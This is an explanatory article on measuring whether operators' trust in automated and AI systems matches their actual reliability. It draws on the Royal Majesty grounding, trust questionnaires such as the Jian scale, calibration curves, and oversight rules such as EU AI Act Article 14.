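# Measuring whether operators' trust in AI matches its actual reliability

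## Trust, reliance and reliability

Trust in automation is a person's expectation that a machine will help them reach their goals when they cannot be sure that it will. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, measure trust because it often differs from what the machine's real performance justifies. An operator (the person who supervises or uses a system in their work) may trust the system too much and miss its failures, or trust it too little and lose its benefits. Researchers test for such a mismatch with trust ratings, curves that plot trust against performance, counts of how operators respond to alarms and advice, and records of what operators check. Most of these methods come from work on autopilots, process plants and warning systems, where someone could usually find out afterwards whether the machine had been right. With recent AI systems,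 the right answer is often unknown, hard to establish or available only after a long delay.

### A cruise ship and a paper mill

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, bound from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island. Its officers thought they were 17 nautical miles (31 kilometres) away, in the shipping lane. *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), traces the error to the GPS antenna cable. About 52 minutes out of port, the cable connection had separated enough for the receiver to lose its satellites. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimated the ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed, with no correction for wind or current. It chirped for one second and showed the letters "SOL" and "DR" on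 a small display. The autopilot could not detect the change and kept steering by the receiver's figures, and nobody noticed for more than 34 hours.

The officers had the means to notice the GPS error. A second receiver, for the land-based radio system Loran-C, showed the correct position at the site of the grounding, and the investigators found no sign that it had failed earlier. The officers plotted the ship's position on a chart every hour, but they took the coordinates from the GPS, so the plots could not reveal an error in it. On the last evening the lookouts reported red lights that ships in the lane do not normally see, and then blue and white water ahead. The second officer did not see a buoy that he should have passed, but he told the master that he had. He testified that he did so because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". The NTSB listed the officers' overreliance on automation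 among the probable causes, along with poor training, poor design and the second officer's failure to act on the cues. It also suggested that three and a half years of dependable GPS may have convinced the officers that they no longer needed a second source.

Too little trust in automation rarely causes an accident that can be investigated. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review whose vocabulary much of the field uses, pairs the grounding of the Royal Majesty, a case of too much trust, with the paper mills that Shoshana Zuboff described in 1988. Some operators there rejected the automatic controllers, and the mills lost some of the potential benefit. Zuboff also recorded what people who ran industrial processes by eye and ear lost to computerisation. One operator, who used to judge a boiler by its sound and the colour of its fire, told her, "I feel uncomfortable being away from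 these sights and smells." Lee and See give no figure for how well the mills' controllers worked, so it is hard to say how wrong the operators were to refuse them.

### An attitude and a behaviour

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman define it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which makes it an intention. Lee and See call this 1995 definition the most widely accepted. Other researchers treat trust as the act of putting oneself at risk.

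Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance using Ajzen and Fishbein's general framework for behaviour. In this framework, information and experience shape a person's beliefs, which lead to an attitude, then an intention and, if circumstances allow, an action. Trust is the attitude, and reliance, which means acting on the system's output instead of one's own judgement, is the action. On the Royal Majesty, the crew believed the GPS had been right for years, trusted it, intended to navigate by it, and plotted its coordinates without comparing them with the Loran-C.

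In Lee and See's model, an operator's intention to rely on automation depends on workload, perceived risk, self-confidence and the effort of switching the automation on, as well as on trust. Time pressure and configuration errors can then stop the operator from acting on that intention. So an operator may trust a system and still not rely on it, perhaps because they have no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

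An operator may also rely on a system they do not trust. For example, a claims handler with 300 files to clear in a day may think poorly of the AI tool that sorts them but accept its sorting anyway, because otherwise she would leave 200 files unread. Operators may also do this out of curiosity. Lee and See mention some who knowingly accept worse performance for a while to learn how the automation behaves.

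In the workload experiments that Lee and See review, people who monitored highly reliable automation while doing other tasks often missed its failures, while people whose only task was to monitor caught almost all of them. Experienced pilots showed the same pattern as novices. Excessive trust would explain this, but so would a sensible division of attention, in which operators check each instrument about as often as the likelihood and severity of a failure justify. The missed failures alone do not show which explanation is correct. Researchers therefore measure trust and reliance separately, and the correlation between the two is often weak for the same reason.

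Parasuraman and Riley named two ways reliance goes wrong, misuse and disuse. Misuse is relying on automation inappropriately, typically because the operator has unknowingly broken an assumption it depends on. On the Royal Majesty, the assumption was that the receiver could pick up satellite signals. Disuse is rejecting automation that is capable of the job, as the mill operators did. Both words describe behaviour; the corresponding attitudes are overtrust and undertrust. Lee and See say only that overtrust *may* lead to misuse and undertrust to disuse. The claims handler, for example, could misuse her tool without overtrusting it. Lee and See also warn that reliance is often a matter of degree, since an operator may use some of an automated system's modes and watch others closely.

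### Reliable at what, and when

Reliability is how often a system performs correctly on a stated kind of task under stated conditions. A reliability figure means little if it omits either the task or the conditions. The Royal Majesty's receiver could fix the ship's position to within 100 metres with satellites in view, but without them its error grew by an average of about half a nautical mile an hour. Its average accuracy over the ship's three and a half years of service would have been excellent, but that average would not have helped the officers judge its accuracy on the night of 10 June, when it had no satellite signal.

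The reliability of the Patriot, a US missile defence system, also depended on the task. Razin and Alexander (2024), in *Developing AI Trust*, an introduction for people who test military systems, report that in the 2003 Iraq war the Patriot intercepted all nine of the ballistic missiles it engaged. In the same war it shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18C, killing three allied airmen. Those deaths came from failures at a different task, telling friendly aircraft from missiles. The Army had tested that task with a few intercept tests against aircraft, tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated flights. Friendly aircraft flew tens of thousands of sorties in the war, many with features that had not come up in testing. The operators had the time and the means to examine the tracks and call off both engagements. Their training had taught them to trust the system, though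 Razin and Alexander stress that many other factors contributed.

The cost of an error matters as well. Suppose an AI tool drafts letters and gets 99 in 100 right, and that a check takes two minutes and always finds the mistake. If an unnoticed mistake costs an hour to put right, the expected loss per unchecked letter is 0.01 × 60 = 0.6 minutes, and checking every letter wastes time. If the mistake costs ten hours, the expected loss is 6 minutes and checking pays. In general, with reliability *r*, cost of an unnoticed error *C* and cost of a check *k*, an operator should check when

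(1 − *r*) × *C* > *k*.

Here the two sides are equal when a mistake wastes 200 minutes. The tool is 99% reliable throughout, yet the right amount of reliance changes completely. Razin and Alexander similarly argue that how far a system deserves trust depends on the user's goals, the environment, the constraints and the level of risk. An operator about to use a system and a regulator about to approve it may therefore need different evidence.

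### Performance, process and purpose

People trust machines on different grounds, and only some of these grounds concern how often the machine is right. Lee and See, following earlier work by Lee and Moray, distinguish three:

- Performance is what the automation does: its record so far, its reliability and its predictability.
- Process is how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation.
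- Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether people are using it as the designers intended.

Razin and Alexander similarly divide trust into trust in a system's competence, in its adherence to norms and laws, and in its support for the user's goal.

The officers of the Royal Majesty had good grounds of the first kind and weak ones of the other two. They depended on an alarm that sounded when the GPS position and the autopilot's own dead-reckoned position differed by more than 200 metres. When the GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, both positions came from the same compass and speed log, so they agreed almost perfectly and the alarm did not sound. The NTSB thought the officers probably did not know about this limitation. As for purpose, the autopilot's makers told the investigators that they had expected the Loran-C to take over if the GPS lost its signal. Nobody had told them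 that the receiver would switch to dead reckoning.

Some evidence suggests that operators distinguish between these grounds. Lee and Moray asked people running a simulated pasteurisation plant to rate their trust on three scales, one for each. Changes in how well the system performed had their largest effect on the performance rating, and the presence or absence of a fault had its largest effect on the process rating. Muir and Moray found that operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose began with high purpose-based trust, before they had any record of its performance. A rating from someone's first day with a system may therefore reflect the documentation more than the system itself.

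An operator's trust can rest on beliefs about how well a system performs, whether its method suits the case at hand, and whether its designers meant it for this use. Only the belief about performance can be compared directly with an accuracy figure. If an operator expects a system to get 90 of the next 100 cases right and it gets 70, the operator has overestimated it by 20 cases. A general question such as "How much do you trust this system?" invites an answer that mixes all three beliefs, so an operator who gives a low answer about an accurate system is not necessarily mistaken. On a ship, for example, the operator may have noticed that nobody aboard can explain what happens when the antenna fails.

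### What a test of the match needs

Any test of whether trust fits performance needs three things:

1. A measure of the operator's trust or behaviour, such as a rating, an estimate of the error rate, or a log of what they accepted, overrode and checked.
2. A measure of the system's performance on the same task, under the same conditions. This requires ground truth, the correct answer or actual outcome against which to score each output.
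3. A rule for comparing the two.

A trust rating or acceptance rate that equals a system's accuracy does not necessarily show that the operator's trust matches its reliability. Suppose an operator rates their trust at 80 out of 100 and the system is right 80% of the time. These numbers match only if a rating of 80 means "I expect it to be right 80% of the time", and few rating scales define their points that way. Acceptance rates can also mislead. If the system produces 100 outputs, 80 of them right, and the operator accepts 80, they may have accepted exactly the right ones. They may also have accepted 60 right ones and all 20 wrong ones, and rejected 20 right ones, making 40 mistakes at the same acceptance rate. Lee and See compare the level of trust with the level of capability, and add separate criteria for whether trust changes when capability changes and whether it applies to the right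 function at the right time.

The NTSB's investigation was a test of this kind, although it had no measure of trust. The investigators used testimony and charts to establish the officers' behaviour, and the ship's logs to reconstruct the receiver's performance. They applied a rule from seamanship that a navigator should use at least two independent sources of position. An officer who didn't compare two sources was, by that rule, already relying too much on the GPS on every earlier voyage when it worked. A rule based only on outcomes would have found fault only with the voyage under investigation.

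### The research and its users

Sheridan argued in 1975 that trust might govern how people deal with automation, as it governs how they deal with each other. In 1987 Muir argued that trust in a machine develops in stages, much as trust between people does. Lee and Moray then studied trust in laboratory experiments. Their 1992 study distinguished performance, process and purpose as bases of trust. Their 1994 study added the operator's self-confidence, and found that operators who had high confidence in themselves and little trust in the automatic controller tended to take manual control. Parasuraman and Riley published their paper on the misuse and disuse of automation in 1997, and Lee and See reviewed the research in 2004. This work did not produce agreement on how to measure trust. Razin and Alexander count more than a hundred definitions of trust in technology and more than 60 proposed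 measures of trust in AI and autonomous systems.

The US Defense Department wants to measure whether operators' trust in AI systems matches their reliability before it gives the systems to soldiers. In 2023 its research and engineering office and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University launched the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation, or CaTE. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI and DOD Center To Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems*, there was no established standard for testing and measuring calibrated trust in AI, and the centre's job is to develop one. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, by Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, describes the part of this work that concerns weapons. An Army laboratory collected trust measures from more than 80 soldiers in table-top exercises, mock combat and simulations, and wrote a survey for AI weapon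 systems. The researchers also used a live exercise to build a virtual one with the same terrain, controllers and systems.

In the EU, the demand comes from Article 14 of the AI Act, which covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires these systems to be supplied to users in a form that lets the people overseeing them understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret, override or stop it, and "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on its output. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must also separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions, for example in law enforcement.

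None of this applies yet. The National Law Review gives the original date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring, credit and policing, as 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Article 14 contains no measure of or threshold for over-reliance. Awareness of automation bias is a weak substitute for either, since an overseer can understand the bias and still approve a wrong output. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes effective human oversight as a key example of a requirement that traditional compliance testing cannot easily address.

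## Questionnaires and ratings of trust

Most researchers measure operators' trust with questionnaires. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI use them. The answers are recorded as numbers, but few of the scales tie those numbers to a success rate.

### The main instruments

*Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998) introduced the most widely used questionnaire, which appeared in a journal in 2000. Respondents rate 12 statements about a system from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". The other seven express trust or something close to it, such as "The system is reliable", "The system has integrity" and "I am familiar with the system". Researchers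 usually reverse the distrust scores and average all 12. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) reviewed 96 papers that tried to bring people's trust into line with a system's capabilities, and found this scale in 16 of them.

Jian and colleagues based the statements on a study of words related to trust. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English described trust and sorted a list of related terms. Then 120 people rated how closely each of 96 words related to trust or distrust, and 30 people judged how similar the 30 highest-rated words were, pair by pair. The researchers grouped these words by similarity and wrote a statement for each group. The participants were not rating any particular machine, and the researchers said the scale still needed testing on people who were using one.

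In *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, a meta-analysis of trust questionnaires, Razin and Feigh (2023) criticise the questionnaire by Jian and colleagues on two grounds. First, the word selection favoured emotionally strong words and dropped "competence" and "predictability", so the questionnaire includes little about how well a system performs, which researchers often use it to measure. Second, the statements seem to be based on the wrong data. Jian and colleagues made separate sets of word groups for trust in machines and trust between people. They wrote that they had used the machine set, but the words they list beside each statement match the set for people. According to Razin and Feigh, using the machine set would replace the statement that the system is reliable with one that it is loyal.

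Older ratings stay closer to performance. In Muir's 1987 questionnaire, operators answer nine questions about a system they have used, on matters such as its predictability and dependability. Lee and Moray had operators rate only their trust in the automatic controller and their confidence in working without it. Razin and Feigh no longer recommend Muir's questions, because researchers have rarely tested them and the early experiments had only 6 to 12 participants each. However, they cite a study in which the answers followed the system's error rate more closely than its uncertainty, which gives some support for using the questions to compare trust with reliability.

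Madsen and Gregor's 2000 questionnaire has 25 items in five groups, with a 12-point response scale from "not at all" to "very much". In 2017 Chancey and colleagues matched three of the groups to Lee and See's grounds for trust: perceived reliability to performance, perceived understandability to process, and faith to purpose. An operator can therefore score high on performance and low on process, for example if they find that a tool works but don't understand how.

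These questionnaires all take too long to fill in every few minutes. To follow trust during a task, experimenters have participants answer a single question or move a slider at set intervals. A single item is quick, but the answers vary a lot from one occasion to the next and don't show why they changed. As a compromise, *Measuring Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) offers three statements from the Jian scale, about the respondent's confidence in the system, its reliability and whether the respondent can trust it.

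### Three different questions

Researchers who ask about trust may have any of three questions in mind, and the answers are not interchangeable.

| Question | Form of the answer | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| How much do you trust it? | A point on a scale | Other ratings on the same scale |
| How often is it right? | A percentage, or a number of cases out of 100 | Its measured accuracy on the same kind of case |
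| Is this answer right? | Yes or no, or a probability | The correct answer in that case |

Only the last two use the same units as accuracy. A researcher can check an operator's estimate of how often an aid is right directly against the aid's record. If an operator says there is a 90% chance that a particular answer is right, one case cannot prove her wrong, but a few hundred such answers can. Researchers use calibration curves to make this comparison.

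An operator can know how often an aid is right without being able to tell which of its answers are right. Suppose an aid is right in 80 of 100 cases, and the operator correctly says so. Asked about each case in turn, she also marks 80 answers as right, but these are 64 of the 80 right answers and 16 of the 20 wrong ones. Counting the 4 wrong answers she marked as wrong, she has judged 68 cases correctly, which is what she could expect from marking 80 answers at random.

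Razin and Feigh point out that someone may think a machine is accurate 80% of the time but be only 30% sure of that figure. A new user and a veteran may both say "80%", but the new user should revise her estimate much faster when errors start. Researchers can gauge how sure people are by asking for a range as well as a best guess.

### What a rating of 5.2 means

For example, an operator might use an aid that sorts invoices correctly 80% of the time. On the Jian scale, she rates the five statements of distrust 1, 1, 2, 3 and 2, which become 7, 7, 6, 5 and 6 when reversed. She rates the seven statements of trust 5, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5 and 4. The total is 62, and the mean is 62 ÷ 12, or about 5.2.

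Is that too high or too low for an aid that is 80% accurate? One might turn the rating into a percentage, but there are several ways to do so:

- As a share of the maximum, 5.2 ÷ 7 = 74%.
- As a share of the distance from the bottom of the scale to the top, (5.2 − 1) ÷ (7 − 1) = 70%.
- If the bottom of the scale stands for an aid no better than a coin toss on a yes-or-no task, 50% + 0.70 × 50% = 85%.

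The operator undertrusts the aid under the first two conversions and overtrusts it under the third. The form gives no reason to prefer one conversion over another. All three also require assuming that the steps between points on the scale are equal and that the operator had a success rate in mind when she answered.

An operator who sorts invoices with an AI aid gave a 3 to "The system provides security" because her task has little to do with security, and a 4 to "I am familiar with the system" because she started last month. If she answers 6 to both a year later and changes no other answer, her mean across all the statements rises to 5.6, although her opinion of the aid's accuracy is the same. Her score also depends on which statements a researcher averages. Her original answers give 4.4 on the seven statements of trust alone and 5.0 on McGrath and colleagues' three.

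Experiments often avoid the conversion by comparing groups. One group works with a highly reliable system and another with a less reliable one, and if the first group gives higher ratings, the researchers conclude that its trust is calibrated. This was the most common method in the papers Wischnewski and colleagues reviewed, but they object that it is only a relative measure. Suppose a 90% accurate aid gets a mean rating of 5.5 and a 60% accurate one gets 4.5. Participants trust the more accurate aid more, but both groups may still expect too much or too little of their aid.

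The comparison also depends on both groups reading the statements the same way. *Measurement Equivalence of the System Trustworthiness Scale Across Tasks* treats this as a condition to test before comparing group means. Baggage screeners and radiologists, for example, may understand "dependable" differently.

A simple remedy is to ask about frequency on the same form. If our operator also writes that she expects 90 correct invoices in 100, the researcher knows that she overestimates the aid by 10 percentage points, without having to interpret her rating of 5.2.

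### Do the scales measure one thing?

Even without units, a scale is more useful if its items measure one attitude. Researchers check this with factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of items that people answer alike. If all 12 Jian statements measure a single attitude, someone who scores high on trust should score correspondingly low on distrust.

Jian and colleagues believed that trust and distrust were opposites. For trust in machines, they found a correlation of −0.95 between how strongly a word related to trust and how strongly it related to distrust. But this correlation is across words, so it shows only that the words have opposite meanings. An operator may still both trust and distrust the same aid, for example by being confident in its arithmetic but wary of where it gets its figures.

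When people later used the questionnaire to rate actual or described systems, their answers fell into two groups. Scharowski and colleagues ran a preregistered online experiment in which 1,485 participants watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI. A one-factor model fitted their ratings poorly, and the fit became acceptable only with separate factors for trust and distrust. McGrath and colleagues also found two factors when participants rated AI applications described in writing.

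The second factor may represent distrust, or it may be a side effect of wording, since people tend to answer negative statements alike whatever the subject. Razin and Feigh warn about this wording effect. McGrath and colleagues could not rule it out, but they still consider the total score fit for use because answers to all 12 items are consistent with one another. Scharowski and colleagues want researchers to measure trust and distrust separately. Reporting both scores seems safer, since readers can combine them later but cannot recover them from an average.

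A bigger problem is that two respectable trust scales may disagree. *Multilevel Confirmatory Factor Analysis Reveals Two Distinct Human–Automation Trust Constructs* (Yamani et al., 2024) pooled four flight-simulator experiments in which 129 undergraduates filled in both the Jian and Chancey scales. The participants worked with an imperfect alerting system and rated it more than once, so the researchers could separate differences between people from changes within one person.

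The Jian scale had the expected two factors, and the Chancey scale had the expected three (performance, process and purpose), but the overall scores were only weakly related. The Jian scale's trust factor predicted all three Chancey factors to a small or medium degree, while its distrust factor predicted none of them.

The choice of scale would have changed the conclusions of some of these experiments. In one, ratings on the Jian scale were higher when participants had three tasks at once instead of two, while ratings on the Chancey scale were about the same. In another, a heavier workload lowered trust on the Chancey scale but not on the Jian scale. The participants were all students using one simple alerting system that failed at random, so the two scales might agree better in other settings. Even so, they seem unlikely to measure the same quantity.

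Many other questionnaires have had less scrutiny. Razin and Feigh found 62 in a sample of 173 experiments, and about a third of the experiments used a questionnaire that the researchers had made up themselves. They found no published test of quality for 24% of the 62. For another 24%, the only test was Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer the items and has a maximum of 1. Researchers can easily get a high alpha by asking nearly the same thing several times. Razin and Feigh treat values above 0.95 as a sign of redundancy, and McGrath and colleagues' three statements score 0.97.

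Razin and Feigh's meta-analysis also found only a loose link between general trust and beliefs about performance. It combined the questionnaires' results into partial correlations, which measure the link between two things after allowing for others. General trust had a partial correlation of 0.47 with belief in a system's capability, 0.40 with the belief that it would follow norms and laws, and 0.37 with the belief that it shared the user's goals. These averages are rough because the studies behind the capability and shared-goals figures varied a great deal. Still, if capability is only slightly more strongly linked to general trust than the other two beliefs are, a general trust rating is a poor substitute for an estimate of accuracy.

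### Scales for language models

De Duro, Veltri and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Identifying Factors of Individuals' Trust in Large Language Models*, argue that older scales miss something when a system can hold a conversation. They wrote eight statements, half about emotional trust and half about reasoned trust, each rated on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They first tried the statements on respondents simulated by GPT-4, then gave them to 1,000 people in the United States. They analysed the items using answers from the 521 people who had used a language model. They dropped two statements, and the remaining six formed two factors, which they named closeness and reliance.

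The scale did very well by the usual statistical standards. Its comparative fit index, for which 1 is perfect and 0.95 is a common threshold, was 0.995 on a separate part of the sample. But a good fit does not guarantee that each statement measures what it is meant to measure. One of the six statements reads, "Despite trusting LLMs' results overall, the last word is always mine." Someone who agrees with all of it checks the model's work and decides for herself. Her agreement still counts towards "reliance", because people who agreed with this statement also tended to agree with the others. De Duro and colleagues suggest that respondents may have reacted to the opening clause and ignored the rest.

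Scores on the questionnaire rose with respondents' openness and extraversion and fell with their neuroticism, so they partly reflect personality. Because the statements are about language models in general, there is no accuracy figure to compare the scores with. A model may be excellent at summarising contracts and poor at citing case law, and an employer needs to know how well the operator expects it to do each task.

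McGrath and colleagues tested the Jian scale on more specific applications. They had 270 people read about a self-driving car, an assistant that helps choose a phone plan, or a medical diagnosis app, each performing either well or badly. In all three cases, trust was higher for the version that performed well, by 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations. This suggests the scale is good at detecting differences in trust, but it does not establish what rating an 80% accurate diagnosis app should get.

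### What asking adds

Despite these faults, ratings can show changes in trust that records of behaviour miss. Scharowski and colleagues argue that if trust is an attitude, a study that records only reliance has not measured it. The claims handler with 300 files to clear in a day accepts the AI tool's sorting whether or not she has begun to doubt it, so her log looks the same either way. A monthly rating could reveal her doubt, and her manager could look into it before a quieter month gives her time to start rejecting the tool's work.

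Ratings can also help explain a change in trust. An operator whose score falls on process but not on performance may need an explanation of the tool more than a better tool. Wischnewski and colleagues note that few researchers analyse these parts separately, even when their questionnaire contains them. Two studies that did so found that the same treatment affected the parts differently.

A trust rating may reflect how serious errors are, which an estimate of their frequency leaves out. Razin and Feigh describe work on a questionnaire for air traffic control in which a single accident damaged trust more than frequent false alarms did. When errors can kill people, an operator has reason to demand more of the system after an accident than before. Her trust may reasonably drop sharply even if the system's reliability and her estimate of its error rate have barely changed.

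McGrath and colleagues could explain more than 70% of the variation in people's intention to use an application once they included trust scores. This does not show how well ratings predict behaviour, because participants reported their intention in a questionnaire and had only read about the system.

The wording of a questionnaire can create some of the attitude it is supposed to measure. Razin and Feigh warn that asking about deception can make people suspicious, and the first item on the Jian scale is "The system is deceptive". After reading it, an operator who had never thought her invoice sorter could deceive her may begin to wonder whether it does.

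The timing of a questionnaire can cause a different error. Suppose an operator's trust is 6 for the first 25 minutes of a session and drops to 2 for the last five, after a failure. Her average over the session is 5.3. A questionnaire at the end might produce 5.3, 2 or something in between, depending on what she remembers and how she weighs it. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, consider infrequent ratings a poor fit for an attitude that changes during use. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026), a study of people working with a talking robot, found high internal consistency in both of its trust questionnaires. It still interpreted the answers alongside records of behaviour, because ratings given afterwards may miss changes from moment to moment.

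### Ratings that change when accuracy does not

A trust rating can change even when the system's accuracy does not. In one of the experiments that Yamani and colleagues pooled, participants steered with a joystick while a 70% reliable alerting system monitored the engine gauges. When the steering became harder, they rated the alerting system lower on both scales, and even the performance rating on the Chancey scale fell. They may have noticed more of its mistakes when they were busy, or blamed it for a difficult session.

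A system's manner and reputation can raise trust ratings. Wischnewski and colleagues cite experiments in which people placed more trust in a system that was human-like or had a good reputation. They call the added trust unwarranted, because neither feature makes the system more reliable, and they warn that a developer could use both to make a poor system look better. Trust based on reputation is perhaps easier to defend, since a good reputation sometimes reflects a good record, while a friendly voice is no evidence of accuracy.

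Perceived fairness affects trust ratings about as much as performance does. In a second study, McGrath and colleagues described AI applications that acted with more or less integrity, meaning fairness and loyalty to the user's goals. Trust differed by 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations, at least as wide a range as for good and bad performance. For the phone-plan assistant, integrity made a larger difference than performance had. Lower trust may have been reasonable, since an assistant that favours one phone company will probably recommend some wrong plans. But a researcher who sees only the lower rating cannot tell whether people expect more errors or dislike how the assistant behaves.

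Language models make this harder, because they can write fluent and friendly text whether or not it is correct. De Duro and colleagues' scale includes closeness as part of trust, so a warmer style could raise a user's score without making the model's answers more accurate. None of the experiments above varied a language model's style while holding its answers fixed, so they don't measure the size of this effect.

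Such an experiment would give two groups the same answers with the same errors, in plain wording for one group and in warm or flattering wording for the other, and ask each group all three questions. If the warm wording raised only the trust rating, people would like the model more without being misled about its accuracy. If it also raised their estimate of how often the model is right, they would have formed a false belief whose size could be measured in percentage points. The most worrying result would be on the third question, if warm or flattering wording led people to accept wrong answers they would have spotted in plain wording.

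## Calibration, resolution and specificity

To describe how well a person's trust matches a system's capabilities, Lee and See define three properties of trust:

- Calibration is the correspondence between a person's trust in the automation and the automation's capabilities. Trust above the capabilities is overtrust. Lee and See call trust below them distrust; undertrust is the more common word now.
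- Resolution is how precisely a judgement of trust differentiates levels of capability. It is poor when a wide range of capability maps onto a narrow range of trust.
- Specificity is how far trust attaches to a particular part or aspect of the system. If functional specificity is high, a person trusts each function or mode according to its own capability, and if it is low, she trusts the system as a whole. If temporal specificity is high, her trust follows capability from moment to moment, and if it is low, it follows only long-term changes.

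Good calibration on average can hide poor specificity. Suppose an AI tool reads the amount due on an invoice correctly 95% of the time and picks the right cost centre 65% of the time. If it performs both functions equally often, it is right 80% of the time. An operator who expects 80% from each function has the average right, but she overtrusts the cost centres by 15 points and undertrusts the amounts by 15. If picking cost centres later makes up nine-tenths of the work, the tool's overall accuracy drops to 68%. Her 80% is then too high even on average, although the tool's accuracy on each function hasn't changed.

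All three properties relate trust to capability, so a trust rating alone cannot establish overtrust. Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Trust is Enough?*, set cut-offs for a trust questionnaire using answers from 938 people who had watched short videos about facial recognition. They treat "I trust it completely" as a sign of possible overtrust, without measuring how well the systems worked. But they ask researchers to interpret scores in context. Context matters here because complete trust can be warranted, as it is for a pocket calculator's addition.

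*Trust in automated vehicles* argues that assessing the balance between trust and capability is more informative than measuring it objectively. One of its examples of poor calibration is a person who distrusts an automated car that drives safely and obeys the law. But calling that distrust a mistake requires evidence that the car drives safely. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* accepts that a direct test needs independent evidence of performance. Lacking such evidence, its researchers asked users whether their own trust matched the system's performance, but people who overtrust a system will usually answer yes.

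### The calibration curve

A calibration curve plots the system's actual capability on the horizontal axis and the operator's trust, or her estimate of the system's reliability, on the vertical axis. Trust matches capability on the diagonal, where an aid that is 60% accurate gets an estimate of 60%. Points above the diagonal show overtrust and points below it show undertrust. The steepness of an operator's line reflects her resolution. If the line is nearly flat, she gives good and bad aids almost the same estimate.

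Distance from the diagonal is meaningful only if both axes use the same units, which a seven-point trust scale does not provide. Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025) try to solve this in *Quantifying Calibration* by measuring trust, reliance and capability on ratio scales, which have a true zero, while people play a game with a robot.

Suppose three operators each estimate the accuracy of four aids that are right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time. (Chen and colleagues used these four levels in an experiment that Wischnewski and colleagues review.)

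| Operator | 60% aid | 70% aid | 80% aid | 90% aid | Bias | Slope | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 85 | 90 | 95 | +12.5 | 0.5 | 12.5 |
| B | 45 | 55 | 65 | 75 | −15 | 1 | 15 |
| C | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Bias is the mean estimate minus the mean accuracy. Slope is how many points the estimate rises when accuracy rises by one point. Mean absolute error is the average size of the gap between estimate and accuracy, whether the estimate is too high or too low.

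C has the smallest bias and the smallest mean absolute error but cannot tell the best aid from the worst. B has the ideal slope but the largest error. A's and B's estimates both correlate perfectly with true accuracy because they rise in a straight line with it, and correlation does not depend on the line's height or steepness. C's estimates never vary, so they have no correlation with accuracy. No single number is enough to describe how well trust matches reliability. Bias and slope together describe these three operators completely, but only because their lines are straight.

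Which operator does worst depends on the decision. Suppose each operator is right 78% of the time without help and uses an aid only if they expect it to do better. A uses all four aids, including two that are less accurate than A working alone. B and C use none, so they lose the benefit of the 80% and 90% aids. If they instead had to choose one aid for the whole office, A and B would both pick the best one, and C would have to guess.

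Their errors also need different remedies. B's line runs parallel to the diagonal, so adding 15 points corrects every estimate. A fixed adjustment would not help C, who needs to learn what distinguishes the aids.

An operator who noticed only half of the aids' mistakes would arrive at A's estimates. The 60% aid makes 40 mistakes in 100 cases, so if A notices 20 of them, the aid seems to be right 80% of the time. The 90% aid makes 10, and if A notices 5, that aid seems to be right 95% of the time. Unnoticed mistakes inflate the estimates most for the worst aids, which produces both the high bias and the shallow slope. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) varied two conditions that could produce this pattern, how much experience people had with a decision aid and how noticeable its errors were. It assessed the sensitivity of people's estimates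 separately from their calibration.

Averaging across people can hide all of this. The mean estimates of A and B are 62.5, 70, 77.5 and 85, never more than 5 points from the truth, although A is wrong by up to 20 points and B is always wrong by 15. A group's curve may therefore lie close to the diagonal even though nobody in the group is well calibrated.

### How experiments make the comparison

Wischnewski and colleagues found three ways of matching trust with capability in the 96 papers they reviewed.

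The most common method is to compare the mean trust of groups that used better and worse systems. A and B would both pass this test, because it shows only whether people trust better systems more, not whether anyone's trust is at the right level.

Other researchers correlate trust with capability. This uses more of the data but has the same limitation, as A and B's perfect correlations show. Merritt and colleagues use a related measure, trust sensitivity, which is how much a user's trust changes when actual reliability changes. They warn that a very sensitive user may be overreacting. On the curve, a slope of 2 is as far from the ideal slope of 1 as a slope of 0 is.

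The third way, used in 18 of the papers, is to work out the ideal behaviour for a task and measure how far people depart from it. This shows whether people rely on the AI too much or too little, though they may do so to save effort and not because of how much they trust it.

A study can estimate one person's slope only if that person uses systems of different reliability, or one system as its reliability changes. In 49 of the 96 papers, each participant was in only one condition. If the conditions are levels of reliability, such a study can estimate a slope for the group but not for any individual.

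None of the 96 papers reported a field study. The reviewers counted 61 studies in laboratories and 40 online, since some papers had more than one. Of the laboratory studies, 29 explicitly recruited students and 8 recruited experts. Laboratories are attractive partly because the experimenter can set the aid's error rate and so knows it exactly. In a workplace, someone would first have to establish how often the system is right. But laboratory participants usually use the aid for an hour or two, while the officers of the Royal Majesty had used their GPS receiver for three and a half years.

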